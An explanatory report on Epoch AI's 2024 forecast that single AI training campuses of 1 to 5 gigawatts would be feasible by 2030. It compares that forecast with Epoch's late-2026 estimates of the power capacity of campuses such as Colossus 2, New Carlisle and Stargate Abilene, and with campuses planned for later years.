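# Epoch AI's 2024 forecast of 1 to 5 gigawatt campuses for AI training by 2030

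## What Epoch forecast in 2024 and how it reached 1 to 5 gigawatts

Companies train large AI models in data centers, buildings full of specialized chips that may work on a single model for weeks or months. The amount of electricity a developer can supply to the chips at one site limits the size of the model it can train there. In August 2024, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends and makes forecasts from them, estimated that limit and several others in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, by Jaime Sevilla and colleagues.

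The computation used to train the largest models had been growing about fourfold a year. Epoch's researchers asked whether this could continue until 2030 and examined four possible limits: power, chip manufacturing, the supply of training data, and latency, meaning the unavoidable delays as a calculation passes from step to step and from chip to chip. They concluded that the growth could probably continue, and that power was likely to be the first limit. They thought individual campuses of 1 to 5 gigawatts (GW) were "likely possible" by 2030.

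### Power, capacity and computation

A gigawatt is a billion watts, or 1,000 megawatts (MW), and measures how fast energy is used. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a nuclear reactor. Five would supply almost 3 million American homes, according to EnergyNow's *Tech Firms Ask NextEra for Enough Electricity to Power Entire Cities* (2024), a reprint of a Bloomberg interview with the head of a large power company.

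Epoch AI's 2024 forecast is for facility power capacity, the most power a whole site can draw, so it is not directly comparable with figures for IT power or average consumption. IT power is what the computing hardware alone needs. Facility power adds cooling and electrical losses, and the ratio of facility power to IT power is called power usage effectiveness, or PUE. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the documentation for its current database of AI data centers, uses a default PUE at peak load of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for other operators. With those defaults, a site with 1 GW of IT power has 1.2 to 1.4 GW of facility power. Capacity may also be far above average consumption. Epoch AI put the average consumption of all US data centers in 2024 at a little over 20 GW and their capacity at about 40 GW.

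Computation is measured in FLOP, each of which is a single arithmetic operation. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2e25 FLOP (a 2 followed by 25 zeros) to train. If growth continued on trend, the largest training run of 2030 would take about 2e29 FLOP, ten thousand times as many. GPT-4 took about ten thousand times as many as its 2019 forerunner, GPT-2. The number of FLOP in a training run depends on how much power the chips receive, how many operations they perform per second for each watt, and how many days they run.

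### What the forecast covers

Epoch AI estimated how much power a determined developer could get, and left open whether anyone would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars that a training run of 2e29 FLOP would require. The forecast is therefore easier to confirm than to refute, since the absence of a 3 GW campus in 2030 might only mean that nobody wanted to pay for one. The estimate covers only the United States, although Epoch AI noted that developers might come to prefer other countries, and mentioned China's rapid construction of power plants and the United Arab Emirates' favorable permitting rules.

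Every range in Epoch's 2024 work is an 80% interval, meaning Epoch gave an 80% chance that the true value lies inside it. If the remaining 20% divides evenly, Epoch gave a 10% chance that the largest feasible campus would be smaller than 1 GW and a 10% chance that it would be larger than 5 GW. The closest the work comes to a ceiling is a separate remark that training on local power, whether from an adjoining plant or the local grid, is unlikely to exceed 10 GW.

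Epoch's range for a single campus is slightly inconsistent. The summary, the opening of the section on power and the conclusion of the power model all give 1 to 5 GW, while the paragraph that sums up the evidence on single campuses and a later comparison give 2 to 5 GW. The difference matters for a campus of, say, 1.2 GW, which only the first range includes. The fairer reading is 1 to 5 GW, since the lower figure appears in the summary and in the model's conclusion. Epoch gave a separate range of 2 to 45 GW for a training run spread over many sites.

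### How much power a 2030 training run would need

The demand estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B, whose training hardware was public knowledge. Meta trained it with about 4e25 FLOP on 16,000 H100s, the standard Nvidia chip in 2024. An H100 is rated at 700 watts (W). The rest of the server and the network multiply that by 1.96, and a PUE of 1.2 brings the total to about 1,650 W per chip, which Epoch AI rounded to 1,700. At that rate, 16,000 chips need 27 MW.

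The rest of the calculation depends on the 1,700 W figure. In a later analysis of power use inside AI data centers, Epoch AI calculated overhead factors for a newer generation of Nvidia servers: 1.53 for the rest of the server, 1.14 for other IT equipment and 1.4 for the building. Together they multiply 700 W by 2.44, giving about 1,710 W, which is almost the same total as before, although the breakdown is different.

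Six years of growth at 4.1-fold a year would make the largest training run of 2030 about 5,000 times the size of Llama's. The researchers expected power to grow less than that, for three reasons. Chips had been getting 1.28 times more energy-efficient each year, which compounds to about 4 times over six years. Developers seemed likely to move from 16-bit numbers to coarser 8-bit ones, which let an H100 do twice as many operations per second for the same power. And training runs had been lengthening by about 20% a year, so a run in 2030 might last 216 days, 3 times as long as Llama's 72, and draw less power because the same work would be spread over more days.

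4 × 2 × 3 is 24, and 5,000 ÷ 24 is a little over 200. Multiplying 27 MW by 200 gives between 5 and 6 GW, and Epoch settled on 6 GW.

This is more than the top of its own range for a single campus. Much of the excess comes from rounding, since the same growth rates without rounding give about 4.9 GW. Even so, a training run on trend would need a campus at the very top of the range. With only 1 or 2 GW at any one site, a developer would have to split the run between sites, train for much longer or accept a smaller model.

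Epoch reworked the demand side a year later. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper that the group wrote with the Electric Power Research Institute, a research body for the electricity industry, sets out the relation as a formula:

growth in power = growth in computation ÷ (growth in run length × growth in energy efficiency)

The 2024 assumptions, put into this formula, imply that power for the largest run grows about 2.4-fold a year. The 2025 estimate was 2.2- to 2.9-fold, which led to 4 to 16 GW for the largest run of 2030. The figures were higher mainly because the authors expected run lengths to grow by only 10% to 20% a year. Many runs already lasted about 100 days, and a developer whose run takes too long risks losing to a rival who starts later with better chips and methods. The authors also doubted that 8-bit numbers would deliver the full doubling in practice. Epoch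 AI's *Methodology* says that, to its researchers' knowledge, most of the largest training runs did use 8-bit numbers by December 2026.

None of this raised the estimate of supply. Epoch AI cautioned in its summary of the white paper that it had not modeled supply limits in detail and that growth on this scale might not be feasible by 2030. Its report *AI in 2030*, commissioned by Google DeepMind, projects that the largest run will need about 10 GW if the trend holds, but warns that anything beyond a few gigawatts may not be logistically feasible. Projected demand has therefore moved further above the single-campus range since 2024, but this does not show that campuses can supply it.

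### How much power one campus could get

A campus can take its power from a plant next door or from the grid. To judge how much power a neighboring plant could supply, Epoch AI looked at deals companies had already made. The largest was Amazon's. World Nuclear News' *Talen sells carbon-free data centre to Amazon cloud company* (2024) reports that in March 2024 the power company Talen Energy sold Amazon a 960 MW data center campus beside its Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, with a long-term agreement for electricity from the plant. A campus using 960 MW would draw 35 times the power used to train Llama.

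The researchers thought it unlikely that any power station then planned could support an adjoining data center of more than 3 GW by 2030, though they acknowledged that a determined company might build its own. The United States had at least 27 power plants larger than 2.5 GW, up to the 6.8 GW Grand Coulee dam, but long-term contracts probably tied up much of their output. The researchers found only two plants above 3 GW built since 2000, and one of these, a gas plant in Florida, had taken about five years from permit to completion.

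The remaining option was to draw power from the grid. To estimate how much a local grid can carry, Epoch looked at Northern Virginia, the largest data center hub in the country, where nearly 300 data centers had connections for about 5 GW at peak. Dominion, the main utility there, expected its data center load to quadruple in fifteen years. That is growth of about 10% a year, or 1.8-fold over six years, which would bring the region to around 9 GW by 2030; the researchers wrote "around 10 GW". They considered 10 GW an unlikely size for local training because a single campus would then need as much power as all of Northern Virginia's data centers combined in 2030.

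The comparison works better as an upper limit than as an estimate. Five gigawatts spread over 300 data centers is about 17 MW each, whereas a single customer would be requesting all 5 GW at a single site. That request would use up all the growth expected in the region over six years.

The researchers also drew on John Ketchum, chief executive of NextEra Energy, a Florida power company that builds wind and solar farms on a large scale. In a June 2024 Bloomberg interview, reprinted by EnergyNow, Ketchum said technology companies were asking for sites that could take 5 GW. He said sites for 1 GW existed, but finding one for 5 GW would take some work. In a later McKinsey interview, *‘A technology company that delivers electricity’*, he said his company plans for such growth, with "data center hubs" that start on 1,000 acres and expand to 5,000, at about 1 GW per thousand acres. He added that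 customers who bring no generation of their own wait about five years for a grid connection.

The last piece of evidence was a press report that Microsoft and OpenAI executives had discussed a $100 billion project called Stargate. The project might open in 2028 and grow until 2030, "possibly needing as much as 5 gigawatts of power by the end". Epoch AI wrote that its range runs from Amazon's 960 MW contract to the 5 GW campuses that OpenAI, Microsoft and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, were reportedly pursuing.

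### From gigawatts to FLOP

Epoch estimated that 1 to 5 GW could power training runs of 1e28 to 3e29 FLOP. The upper figure can be reconstructed as follows.

1. Five gigawatts divided by 1,700 W is enough for about 2.9 million H100s.
2. At 8-bit precision each H100 can do 2e15 operations a second, and chips four times as efficient would do 8e15 for the same power. Together they could reach about 2.4e22 operations a second.
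3. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. At 40% utilization, the figure Epoch used for training elsewhere in the same work, about 9.4e21 operations a second remain.
4. Three hundred days are about 26 million seconds, which gives 2.4e29 FLOP, or roughly 2e29.

The 40% utilization figure is realistic. At full speed, Llama's 16,000 chips could have done about 1e26 operations in 72 days at 16-bit precision. Training the model took 3.8e25 operations, or 38% of that.

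Other campus sizes and run lengths follow from the same steps:

| Length of run | 1 GW campus | 5 GW campus |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 1.0e28 FLOP | 4.9e28 FLOP |
| 100 days | 1.6e28 FLOP | 8.1e28 FLOP |
| 200 days | 3.3e28 FLOP | 1.6e29 FLOP |
| 300 days | 4.9e28 FLOP | 2.4e29 FLOP |

Epoch's own figure for 100 days at 5 GW is slightly lower, about 7e28 FLOP. The table also accounts for most of the width of the FLOP range. Epoch varied power by a factor of five and run length from two to nine months, and 1 GW for two months gives almost exactly the 1e28 at the bottom of the range.

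A 5 GW campus could provide as much compute as the 6 GW in the demand estimate by running longer. Epoch wrote that 5 GW would be enough for 2e29 FLOP if training lasted more than 300 days. This assumption is strained, because 300 days exceeds the nine-month upper limit Epoch had set elsewhere. If run lengths grew at the midpoint of the range assumed in 2025, they would reach only about 200 days by 2030, according to EPRI, and 5 GW would then fall about a fifth short of 2e29 FLOP.

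### How far the range restates industry plans

The low end of the single-campus range comes from a contract and the high end from a press report. The contract was itself partly a plan. According to UCSB Institute for Energy Efficiency's *AWS Acquires Nuclear Powered Data Center Campus in PA*, Amazon was to develop "up to" 960 MW, with minimum purchases rising in steps of 120 MW over several years. Two utilities were already trying to limit the arrangement to 300 MW. Both the contract and the Stargate plan later changed. Ketchum's remark may not be independent evidence for 5 GW, because he declined to name the companies that had asked for that much, and they could have included those behind Stargate.

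The statistical model adds little independent support for the range, because local power is one of its inputs. Epoch AI explained in the appendix that this input is a spread of plausible values for 2030. The researchers chose such inputs from the evidence they could find and from "our own guesses and intuitions". The model does not derive 5 GW from the cost of substations or the speed at which utilities build lines. The range is an informed judgment about which of the industry's ambitions were believable, with Northern Virginia as a check on the upper end.

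The forecast still has some value. In mid-2024 the largest disclosed training run had used 27 MW, and Epoch needed some confidence to judge that a plan for nearly 200 times that much power was feasible within six years. But if companies build campuses of 1 to 5 GW, that will be at least as much evidence that their plans were sound as that Epoch's method was.

Epoch called its supply estimates conservative because they assumed that power would grow no faster than utilities and independent analysts projected, and utilities had a record of revising such projections sharply upward. In 2022, Georgia Power said it would need 17 times as much electricity as it had forecast 18 months earlier. Developers could also add supply by paying for new plants. Building gas plants for a training run and buying their power would add about 20% to the cost of the chips at 2024 prices, or about 40% by 2030, and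 a gas or solar plant can be built in under two years. The United States had added a net 250 GW of gas capacity between 2000 and 2010.

But the researchers also considered delays in expanding the power supply. A transmission line takes about ten years, new power plants had recently waited about five years to connect to the grid, and a transformer could take two years to arrive. The researchers could not tell how far money would overcome these delays, so they kept to the published projections. "Conservative" is a fair description of the nationwide figures, but it fits the 5 GW campus less well because that number came from the most ambitious plan then in the news, not from a utility's forecast for a single site.

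## Measuring the largest campuses now running

Epoch AI estimates that three AI campuses had at least 1 GW of facility power, the lower end of the forecast, at the end of November 2026: Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to Elon Musk's AI company SpaceXAI; Amazon's campus for the AI developer Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana; and the first site of OpenAI's Stargate project, in Abilene, Texas. All three reached 1 GW in 2026, about four years before the forecast's date of 2030.

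Epoch AI made both the forecast and most of these measurements, so it matters how it made them and which of them are supported by companies' own figures.

### Estimating power from cooling equipment

Nearly all the electricity a data center uses ends up as heat, so its cooling equipment is a guide to how much power it can take. Epoch AI's researchers buy satellite images sharp enough to count the fans on a cooling unit. From the specifications of hundreds of products, they built a statistical model that predicts how much heat a unit can remove, given its type, its floor area and the number and width of its fans. A formula turns the result into IT power:

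IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from sources other than the computing hardware, such as power supplies and lights. One building at a Google site in Omaha has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each. The model estimates their cooling capacity at 210.5 MW, and the water flow listed in a permit converts to about 212 MW.

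When the researchers know how many chips a site has, they multiply that number by the server power per chip and then by 1.14 for other IT equipment. They trust this method more, but companies seldom publish chip counts. Permits also help because they often list the planned buildings and backup generators. Developers often size the generators to power the whole site at peak demand, though this is less common at the largest AI campuses.

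A cooling unit's true capacity can be twice or half what the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it, but the errors found so far are smaller. In two cases where the researchers learned the actual capacity, the model was almost exactly right, and in other cases its predictions were between 77% and 118% of a reference value. They had tuned the model partly on those reference values, so the agreement somewhat overstates its accuracy. Overall, they estimate that an IT power figure should be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth 80% of the time, so an estimate of 1,000 MW means roughly 710 to 1,400 MW.

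Misidentifying equipment can cause a larger error. The researchers once mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin and calculated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling equipment outside, so the model does not cover them, and the New Carlisle estimate must rely on filings, chip efficiency and outside reports.

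Start dates are also uncertain, because a satellite image can show a finished roof but not whether the chips beneath it are running. By default, Epoch AI assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is complete, or later if cooling or power equipment is still missing.

### What the five largest campuses can draw

Two of Epoch AI's pages give different rankings of the largest campuses. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, updated on November 6, lists New Carlisle first with 1,037 MW of IT power and Colossus 2 second with 946 MW. Epoch's data explorer lists Colossus 2 first with 1,246 MW. The explorer's figure is more recent, because Epoch raised it from 946 MW between November 27 and November 30.

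The evidence for 946 MW is good. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* draws on SpaceX's IPO filing, which describes three groups of servers of about 210, 220 and at least 400 MW. These total 830 MW, and multiplying by 1.14 gives 946 MW. Separate estimates based on the site's cooling equipment and gas turbines were about 850 and 900 MW.

In August the researchers expected a third building to bring the total to 1,531 MW by February 2027. In November the total rose by 300 MW, 51% of what that building was due to add, and the estimate of computing capacity also rose by 51% of the expected amount. Most likely, they now count half of the third building's expansion as running. This increase is separate from the campus's connection to the regional grid, which Focal News' *Musk's Colossus 2 AI Data Center Now Drawing Power From TVA Grid* (2026) reported on December 1 as adding nearly a gigawatt of demand. But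 Colossus 2 had been running on gas turbines, so some or all of the grid power may replace power from the turbines.

At New Carlisle, 910 MW of the 1,037 MW has been counted as operational since March. According to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, the rest is in two buildings, which the researchers assumed started running on October 19, nine months after the estimated date their roofs were finished.

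Stargate Abilene has 824 MW in eight buildings of 103 MW each. Clay Magouyrk of Oracle, which owns the chips, told investors on September 10 that six buildings with 618 MW "have now been delivered to the customer", according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. Oracle gave no date for the other two. The researchers count them from November 1, a date they worked out by comparing the progress of building 8 with that of an earlier building. Oracle's figures also provide a check on Epoch AI's method. *AI data centers updates*, Epoch AI's automatic log of changes to its database, shows that the estimate for the complete campus was 843 MW before a revision in late October, 2% more than the present figure.

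The explorer shows Meta's Prometheus, a collection of tents, rented data centers and conventional buildings in New Albany, Ohio, rising from 471 to 676 MW on November 30. Epoch AI entered that increase in advance in *Meta Prometheus*, last updated on October 2, because it expected two gas plants to be complete by November 30, so 471 MW is the last figure supported by direct evidence. Infrared drone video from August 31 showed four of the six tents beside one plant in operation. In September the other plant had all its turbines, but none were running.

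The fifth campus, Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta in Fayetteville, Georgia, has had 636 MW since June, according to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*.

### From IT power to facility power

The forecast's 1,700 W per chip included overhead, so its 1 GW is facility power. At a PUE of 1.2, that corresponds to about 830 MW of IT power. A threshold of 1 GW of IT power would therefore be 20% higher than the forecast's.

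Only Abilene has a published facility figure of its own. Epoch AI compared six estimates, ranging from 139 to 190 MW per building, and settled on 147 MW. Dividing that by 103 MW of IT power gives a peak PUE of about 1.43. The table uses Epoch's defaults for the other sites, with a range for Prometheus and Fairwater Atlanta because outside companies built some or all of the buildings there.

| Campus | IT power | Peak PUE | Facility power |
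|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1,246 MW | 1.4 | 1,744 MW |
| New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | 1.2 | 1,244 MW |
| Stargate Abilene | 824 MW | 1.43 | 1,176 MW |
| Meta Prometheus | 676 MW | 1.2–1.4 | 811–946 MW |
| Fairwater Atlanta | 636 MW | 1.2–1.4 | 763–890 MW |

Two campuses exceed 1 GW of IT power, and a third, Abilene, exceeds 1 GW only in facility power. The top three rank in the same order on both measures. In the early November figures, their order differed because New Carlisle had the most IT power but Colossus 2 had more facility power (1,324 MW versus 1,244 MW). The bottom two could also change places if Prometheus has the lower PUE and Fairwater Atlanta the higher.

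Colossus 2 is the most likely of the three to exceed 1 GW. Even the lowest estimate for June, 850 MW of IT power, would give 1,020 MW at a PUE of only 1.2. New Carlisle is less certain, since an error of a factor of 1.4 could bring it down to about 890 MW. It does not depend on its two newest buildings to exceed 1 GW, though, because the 910 MW counted before October already comes to 1,092 MW at the same PUE. At Abilene, the finished campus is above 1.1 GW in all six estimates, so the main uncertainty is how much of it is running. At 147 MW each, six buildings total 882 MW and seven total 1,029 MW.

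Facility power overstates the computing capacity of a campus with a high PUE. Abilene's 824 MW of IT power would need only 989 MW of facility power at the 2024 forecast's assumed PUE of 1.2. Abilene therefore has slightly less IT power for training than the forecast's 1 GW campus, even though it has more facility power.

### When the campuses passed 1 GW

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) predicted when each of the five campuses would reach 1 GW of facility power. The table compares those predictions with Epoch AI's later estimates, converted in the same way as above.

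| Campus | Land clearing began | First AI capacity | 1 GW predicted | 1 GW reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | Feb. 2024 | June 2025 | Jan. 2026 | Mar. 2026 |
| Colossus 2 | Feb. 2025 | Oct. 2025 | Feb. 2026 | June 2026 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Apr. 2023 | Oct. 2025 | Mar. 2026 | Not yet |
| Meta Prometheus | Apr. 2022 | Oct. 2025 | May 2026 | Not yet |
| Stargate Abilene | May 2024 | Sept. 2025 | July 2026 | Nov. 2026 |

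Every prediction was too early. New Carlisle was about two months late and the other two successes about four, which are long delays for predictions made two to eight months ahead. The true delays may have been slightly shorter, because the estimates rise in large steps. The estimate of Colossus 2's facility power rose from 686 MW in April to 1,324 MW in June, so the campus could have passed 1 GW at any time in between.

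Epoch AI had been counting buildings at Abilene before they were in use. According to its *Changelog*, an April post by Oracle implied that only 200 MW of IT power was operational, or about 300 MW of facility power. In response, Epoch AI moved its date for the last two buildings from July to November.

The misses at Fairwater Atlanta and Prometheus stem more from what the researchers counted. They had called Fairwater Atlanta a borderline case in 2025 and now expect its four buildings to stay at 636 MW of IT power. In April 2026 they removed five data centers and a tent from Prometheus, after an industry expert told them these were not the AI facilities they had assumed. That lowered their figure for the campus's planned computing capacity from the equivalent of 1.2 million H100s to 1.0 million. Waiting for its gas plants also delayed Prometheus.

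Colossus 2 took 1.3 years from the start of land clearing to reach 1 GW, compared with 2.1 years for New Carlisle and 2.4 for Abilene. SpaceXAI's target for Colossus 2 had been 12 months. The company had a head start because it was expanding next to an existing building, and it got power quickly by putting gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi.

Construction times also depend on which events are used as the start and end. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reports that Abilene's first two buildings took a record 12 months, measured from the start of vertical construction to the developer's announcement that they were operational. By Epoch AI's dates, the first building took 16 months from land clearing, and the second was not fully running until three months later.

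### Ways to misread a capacity figure

The most common mistake is to compare IT power with facility power, and companies sometimes publish a third measure, the power of the servers alone. In June 2026, Colossus 2 had 830 MW of server power, 946 MW of IT power and 1,324 MW of facility power, all for the same machines. Epoch AI tracked facility power in November 2025, but its current rankings use IT power, so a campus reaches the "1 GW" of the old predictions before it reaches 1,000 MW in the new tables.

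Some announcements describe planned capacity as already built. In January 2026, Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached 1 GW. According to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*, satellite images that Epoch's researchers published showed only 350 MW of cooling capacity. The researchers estimated that the site was using 239 MW of IT power that month.

Separate sites can also be mistaken for one campus. Heffernan (2026), in *Musk and Colossus*, describes a single Memphis campus with 1.29 GW of IT power and a cost of $48.7 billion, and credits the figures to Epoch. Those figures combine two sites that Epoch lists separately, Colossus 2 as of August and the 340 MW site in Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*. The same problem arises with Project Rainier, the Amazon program that includes New Carlisle. Albergotti (2025), in *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering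 Anthropic's Claude*, reported that the project had a million chips in three states. Amazon's cloud chief said the same month that about half a million were running in Indiana.

A campus normally consumes less power than its capacity. Epoch AI describes Colossus 2 in the explorer as "drawing 1,246 MW", but notes on the same page that average consumption is typically 60% to 80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance. At those rates, New Carlisle would average between 750 and 1,000 MW of facility power, and Abilene between 710 and 940 MW. Only Colossus 2 would average more than 1 GW. The 2024 forecast was for capacity, so New Carlisle and Abilene can meet its lower end without averaging 1 GW.

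## Judging the campuses planned for 2027 to 2030

Three campuses are above 1 GW, but it is unclear how close any campus will come to 5 GW by 2030. The evidence is companies' plans, some of which are much more reliable than others. Plans for sites under construction are the most reliable, because the developer has land, permits and usually some power, and would lose money by stopping. A project that has only a permit or only power can still fail for lack of the other. An announced total may be only an ambition. Companies are now building campuses of 2 to 3 GW, while the 5 GW campuses exist mainly as announcements.

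### Campuses under construction

Epoch AI lists a planned data center only if construction has started and the project has a significant chance of completion. The table shows the five largest by planned capacity, meaning the capacity of the finished site. The facility power figures use Epoch's default PUEs.

| Campus | Planned IT power | Peak PUE | Planned facility power | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
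| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin | 2,263 MW | 1.2 | 2,716 MW | 2028 |
| New Carlisle | 1,925 MW | 1.2 | 2,310 MW | 2028 |
| Stargate New Mexico | 1,750 MW | 1.4 | 2,450 MW | 2028 |
| Meta Hyperion | 1,632 MW | 1.2 | 1,958 MW | 2028 |
| Colossus 2 | 1,531 MW | 1.4 | 2,143 MW | 2027 |

All five campuses would have between 2.0 and 2.7 GW of facility power, about half the forecast's upper end of 5 GW. Even if Fairwater Wisconsin's true IT power were 1.4 times the estimate, the campus would have 3.8 GW, still below that upper end. All five could finish two years late and still be complete by the end of 2030.

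These figures are less certain than those for running campuses. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* (2026) reports no finished roofs or working cooling equipment in a satellite image from June. A permit listed the end of 2027 as the completion date for stormwater construction, and the researchers added a year to be cautious. The developers plan up to 2.45 GW of fuel cells at the site. That is exactly 1.4 times the estimated IT power, so the estimate may just be the planned power supply divided by the default PUE.

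Colossus 2 may grow well beyond the figure in the table. Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026), in *Elon Is Doing It Again*, write that the campus is adding nearly 2 GW in just under a year. They put construction time at about five months for one new building and about four months for a plot just across the Mississippi line. Some of the 2 GW may already be running, and the figure may not refer to IT power. But if they are right, Colossus 2 could overtake Fairwater Wisconsin.

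### What became of the 5 GW Stargate

In 2024 Epoch AI cited Stargate as a single project of Microsoft and OpenAI that might need 5 GW by 2030. Since January 2025 the name has referred to a different project, which Jackson (2025), in *OpenAI Expands Stargate With Five New Data Centers Across the US*, describes as a $500 billion venture of OpenAI, Oracle, the Japanese company SoftBank and the investment firm MGX. In September 2025 OpenAI added five sites to the first one in Abilene, for a total of nearly 7 GW.

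By April 2026, OpenAI planned more than 9 GW of facility power across seven US sites, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). That is almost twice the power in the reported 2024 plan, but no single site would have even half of what that plan called for. The largest site, in New Mexico, was estimated at the time to have a planned 2.2 GW, followed by Shackelford County, Texas, with 2.0 GW. The other five ranged from less than 0.3 GW to 1.4 GW.

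OpenAI had planned to expand at Abilene from about 1.2 GW to 2.1 GW, but decided to put the extra capacity elsewhere. Microsoft then partnered with Crusoe, the developer of the campus, for a 900 MW site next door. Counting both sites, Abilene could still become a 2.1 GW campus, but OpenAI would have only 1.2 GW of it. OpenAI's share is the better figure to compare with the forecast, which concerned the power available to one AI developer for one training run.

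OpenAI's other potential 5 GW campus was in the United Arab Emirates. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) announced a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi with a first phase of 1 GW, called Stargate UAE. The original plan put all 5 GW on ten square miles of land. After war broke out with Iran, Iranian attacks in March 2026 damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE.

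In September, sources told Reuters that the project would probably become a network of data centers across the UAE (The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, 2026). The first phase was to go ahead, with 200 MW due in 2026. G42, the Emirati company in charge, said that work was progressing as planned but that the project's details were under continuous review. Even if the campus were built on one site, it would not count toward Epoch's forecast, which covers only the United States.

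Both successors to the 2024 plan have moved away from a single 5 GW site. A war caused one change, and OpenAI was still adding capacity elsewhere when it made the other, so neither shows that such a site is infeasible. But the upper end of the forecast was based largely on Stargate, so evidence for it now has to come from other projects.

Amazon's 960 MW contract, which supported the lower end of the forecast, changed in a similar way. In November 2024 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees the US transmission grid, rejected a request to increase the power the data center campus could take directly from the Susquehanna nuclear plant from 300 MW to 480 MW. In June 2025 Talen and Amazon announced a new agreement for up to 1,920 MW through 2042, twice the original amount. The power will reach Amazon over the grid, and Amazon may also use it at other sites in Pennsylvania, so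 the contract no longer describes a single campus beside the plant. This matters little for the forecast because larger campuses are now running.

### Announced campuses of 3 GW or more

Meta is building its Hyperion campus in Louisiana. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in July 2025 that it would be able to grow to 5 GW over several years. The plan Epoch tracks comes to about 2 GW of facility power, which is consistent with Meta's statement at the time that it expected 2 GW by 2030 and the rest later. On that schedule, Hyperion would reach 5 GW after the forecast's 2030 date, though Epoch now expects the first 2 GW to be finished in 2028, which leaves two years for further growth.

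The largest proposal from a company that already runs a gigawatt campus is Colossus 3, which SpaceX, Musk's rocket and AI company, wants to build in Cochise County, Arizona. SpaceX has requested up to 6 GW, according to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 3 Named for 6 GW Cochise County Data Center* (2026), which takes the figure from the Arizona radio station KJZZ. That is nearly three-quarters of what the state's biggest utility runs, which Axios (2026) puts at roughly 8.3 GW.

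The county's Planning and Zoning Commission is due to vote on December 9, 2026. *County planners recommend approving SpaceX's Cochise data center, with 13 conditions* (De Leon, 2026) reports that the commission does not have to follow its staff's advice, and that its decision is final unless someone appeals to the Board of Supervisors. Arizona's attorney general has asked the commission to wait for state and federal reviews. Staff counted more than 1,000 public comments and called the response "overwhelmingly opposed".

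County approval would move Colossus 3 only partway from announcement to construction. SpaceX would build in four stages, and before each one it would need letters from two local power cooperatives stating how much power is available. No stage could connect until the cooperatives confirmed the supply. The county does not judge whether the grid can handle the load. State regulators must also approve the energy agreements.

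The size of the proposal is uncertain. *Cochise County staff backs SpaceX’s $50B AI data center near Willcox* (Davis, 2026) gives the cost as $50 billion. Epoch AI expects the New Mexico site to cost $66.3 billion for 1,750 MW of IT power, and at that rate $50 billion would buy only about 1.3 GW. The Arizona figure must either leave out most of the chips or cover only the early stages. The site is also small for 6 GW. SpaceX owns or is buying about 1,351 acres, and the permit would cover 747 of them. The 2 GW site in Shackelford County occupies 1,200 acres, so a 6 GW campus would have to fit more than two and a half times as much power on each acre, even if it used all of SpaceX's land.

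Other proposals also reach 3 GW or more. Commissioners in Box Elder County, Utah, voted unanimously in May to advance a $100 billion, 9 GW project (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Shark Tank's Kevin O'Leary wants to build a massive $100 billion data*). It would use more electricity than the whole state does. The Army wants a 3 GW data center at Fort Bliss in El Paso to start operating by late 2027 (The Texas Tribune, 2026).

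A project in Pinal County, Arizona, shows the risk of counting planned capacity as if it will be built. Holland & Hart's *The Land Use Lesson at La Osa Energy Center* describes a plan for up to 59 data center buildings, which the developer cut to 11 buildings and at most 1 GW. If power fell in proportion, the original plan would have needed about 5 GW. The county's supervisors rejected even the smaller version 4 to 1 in August 2026.

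### Extending the trend to 2030

Past growth points to much larger campuses than those now under construction. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that the record for IT power at a single site had doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The extrapolation is:

future record = present record × 2^(months ÷ 10)

Starting from 1,037 MW at the beginning of November 2026, this gives 3.6 GW in May 2028 and more than 30 GW at the end of 2030. The second figure is hardly believable, because one site would then have more IT power than all US data centers consumed on average in 2024.

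The largest site under construction is planned to have 2.263 GW in the second quarter of 2028, well short of the 3.6 GW on trend. Part of the gap arises because Epoch AI lists only sites where construction has begun. The three campuses that have passed 1 GW took 1.3 to 2.4 years to get there from land clearing, so a company could start a large campus in early 2027 and have it running by mid-2028. Developers also enlarge existing plans, as SpaceX appears to be doing at Colossus 2. The list is therefore closer to a minimum for 2028 than a forecast, and it contains little information about 2030.

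The rest of the gap may be a real slowdown. The ten-month trend began when the largest sites were small enough to run on power that was already available. Growth from 1,037 to 2,263 MW in 18 months would mean a doubling time of about 16 months, or about 21 months starting from the newer estimate of 1,246 MW for Colossus 2. If these slower rates continued to the end of 2030, they would still give 6 to 9 GW of IT power. Growth could therefore fall below its recent pace and still produce a 5 GW campus, but developers would have to keep finding sites where they can double the record again, and none of the campuses in Epoch's list has a tracked plan for that.

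Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months. That is 3.3-fold growth a year, compared with 2.3-fold for power, which implies that computation per watt rose by about 43% a year, faster than the 28% assumed in the 2024 forecast. If the faster improvement lasts, developers will need less power for a given training run and have less reason to build a 5 GW campus.

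### What later forecasts measure

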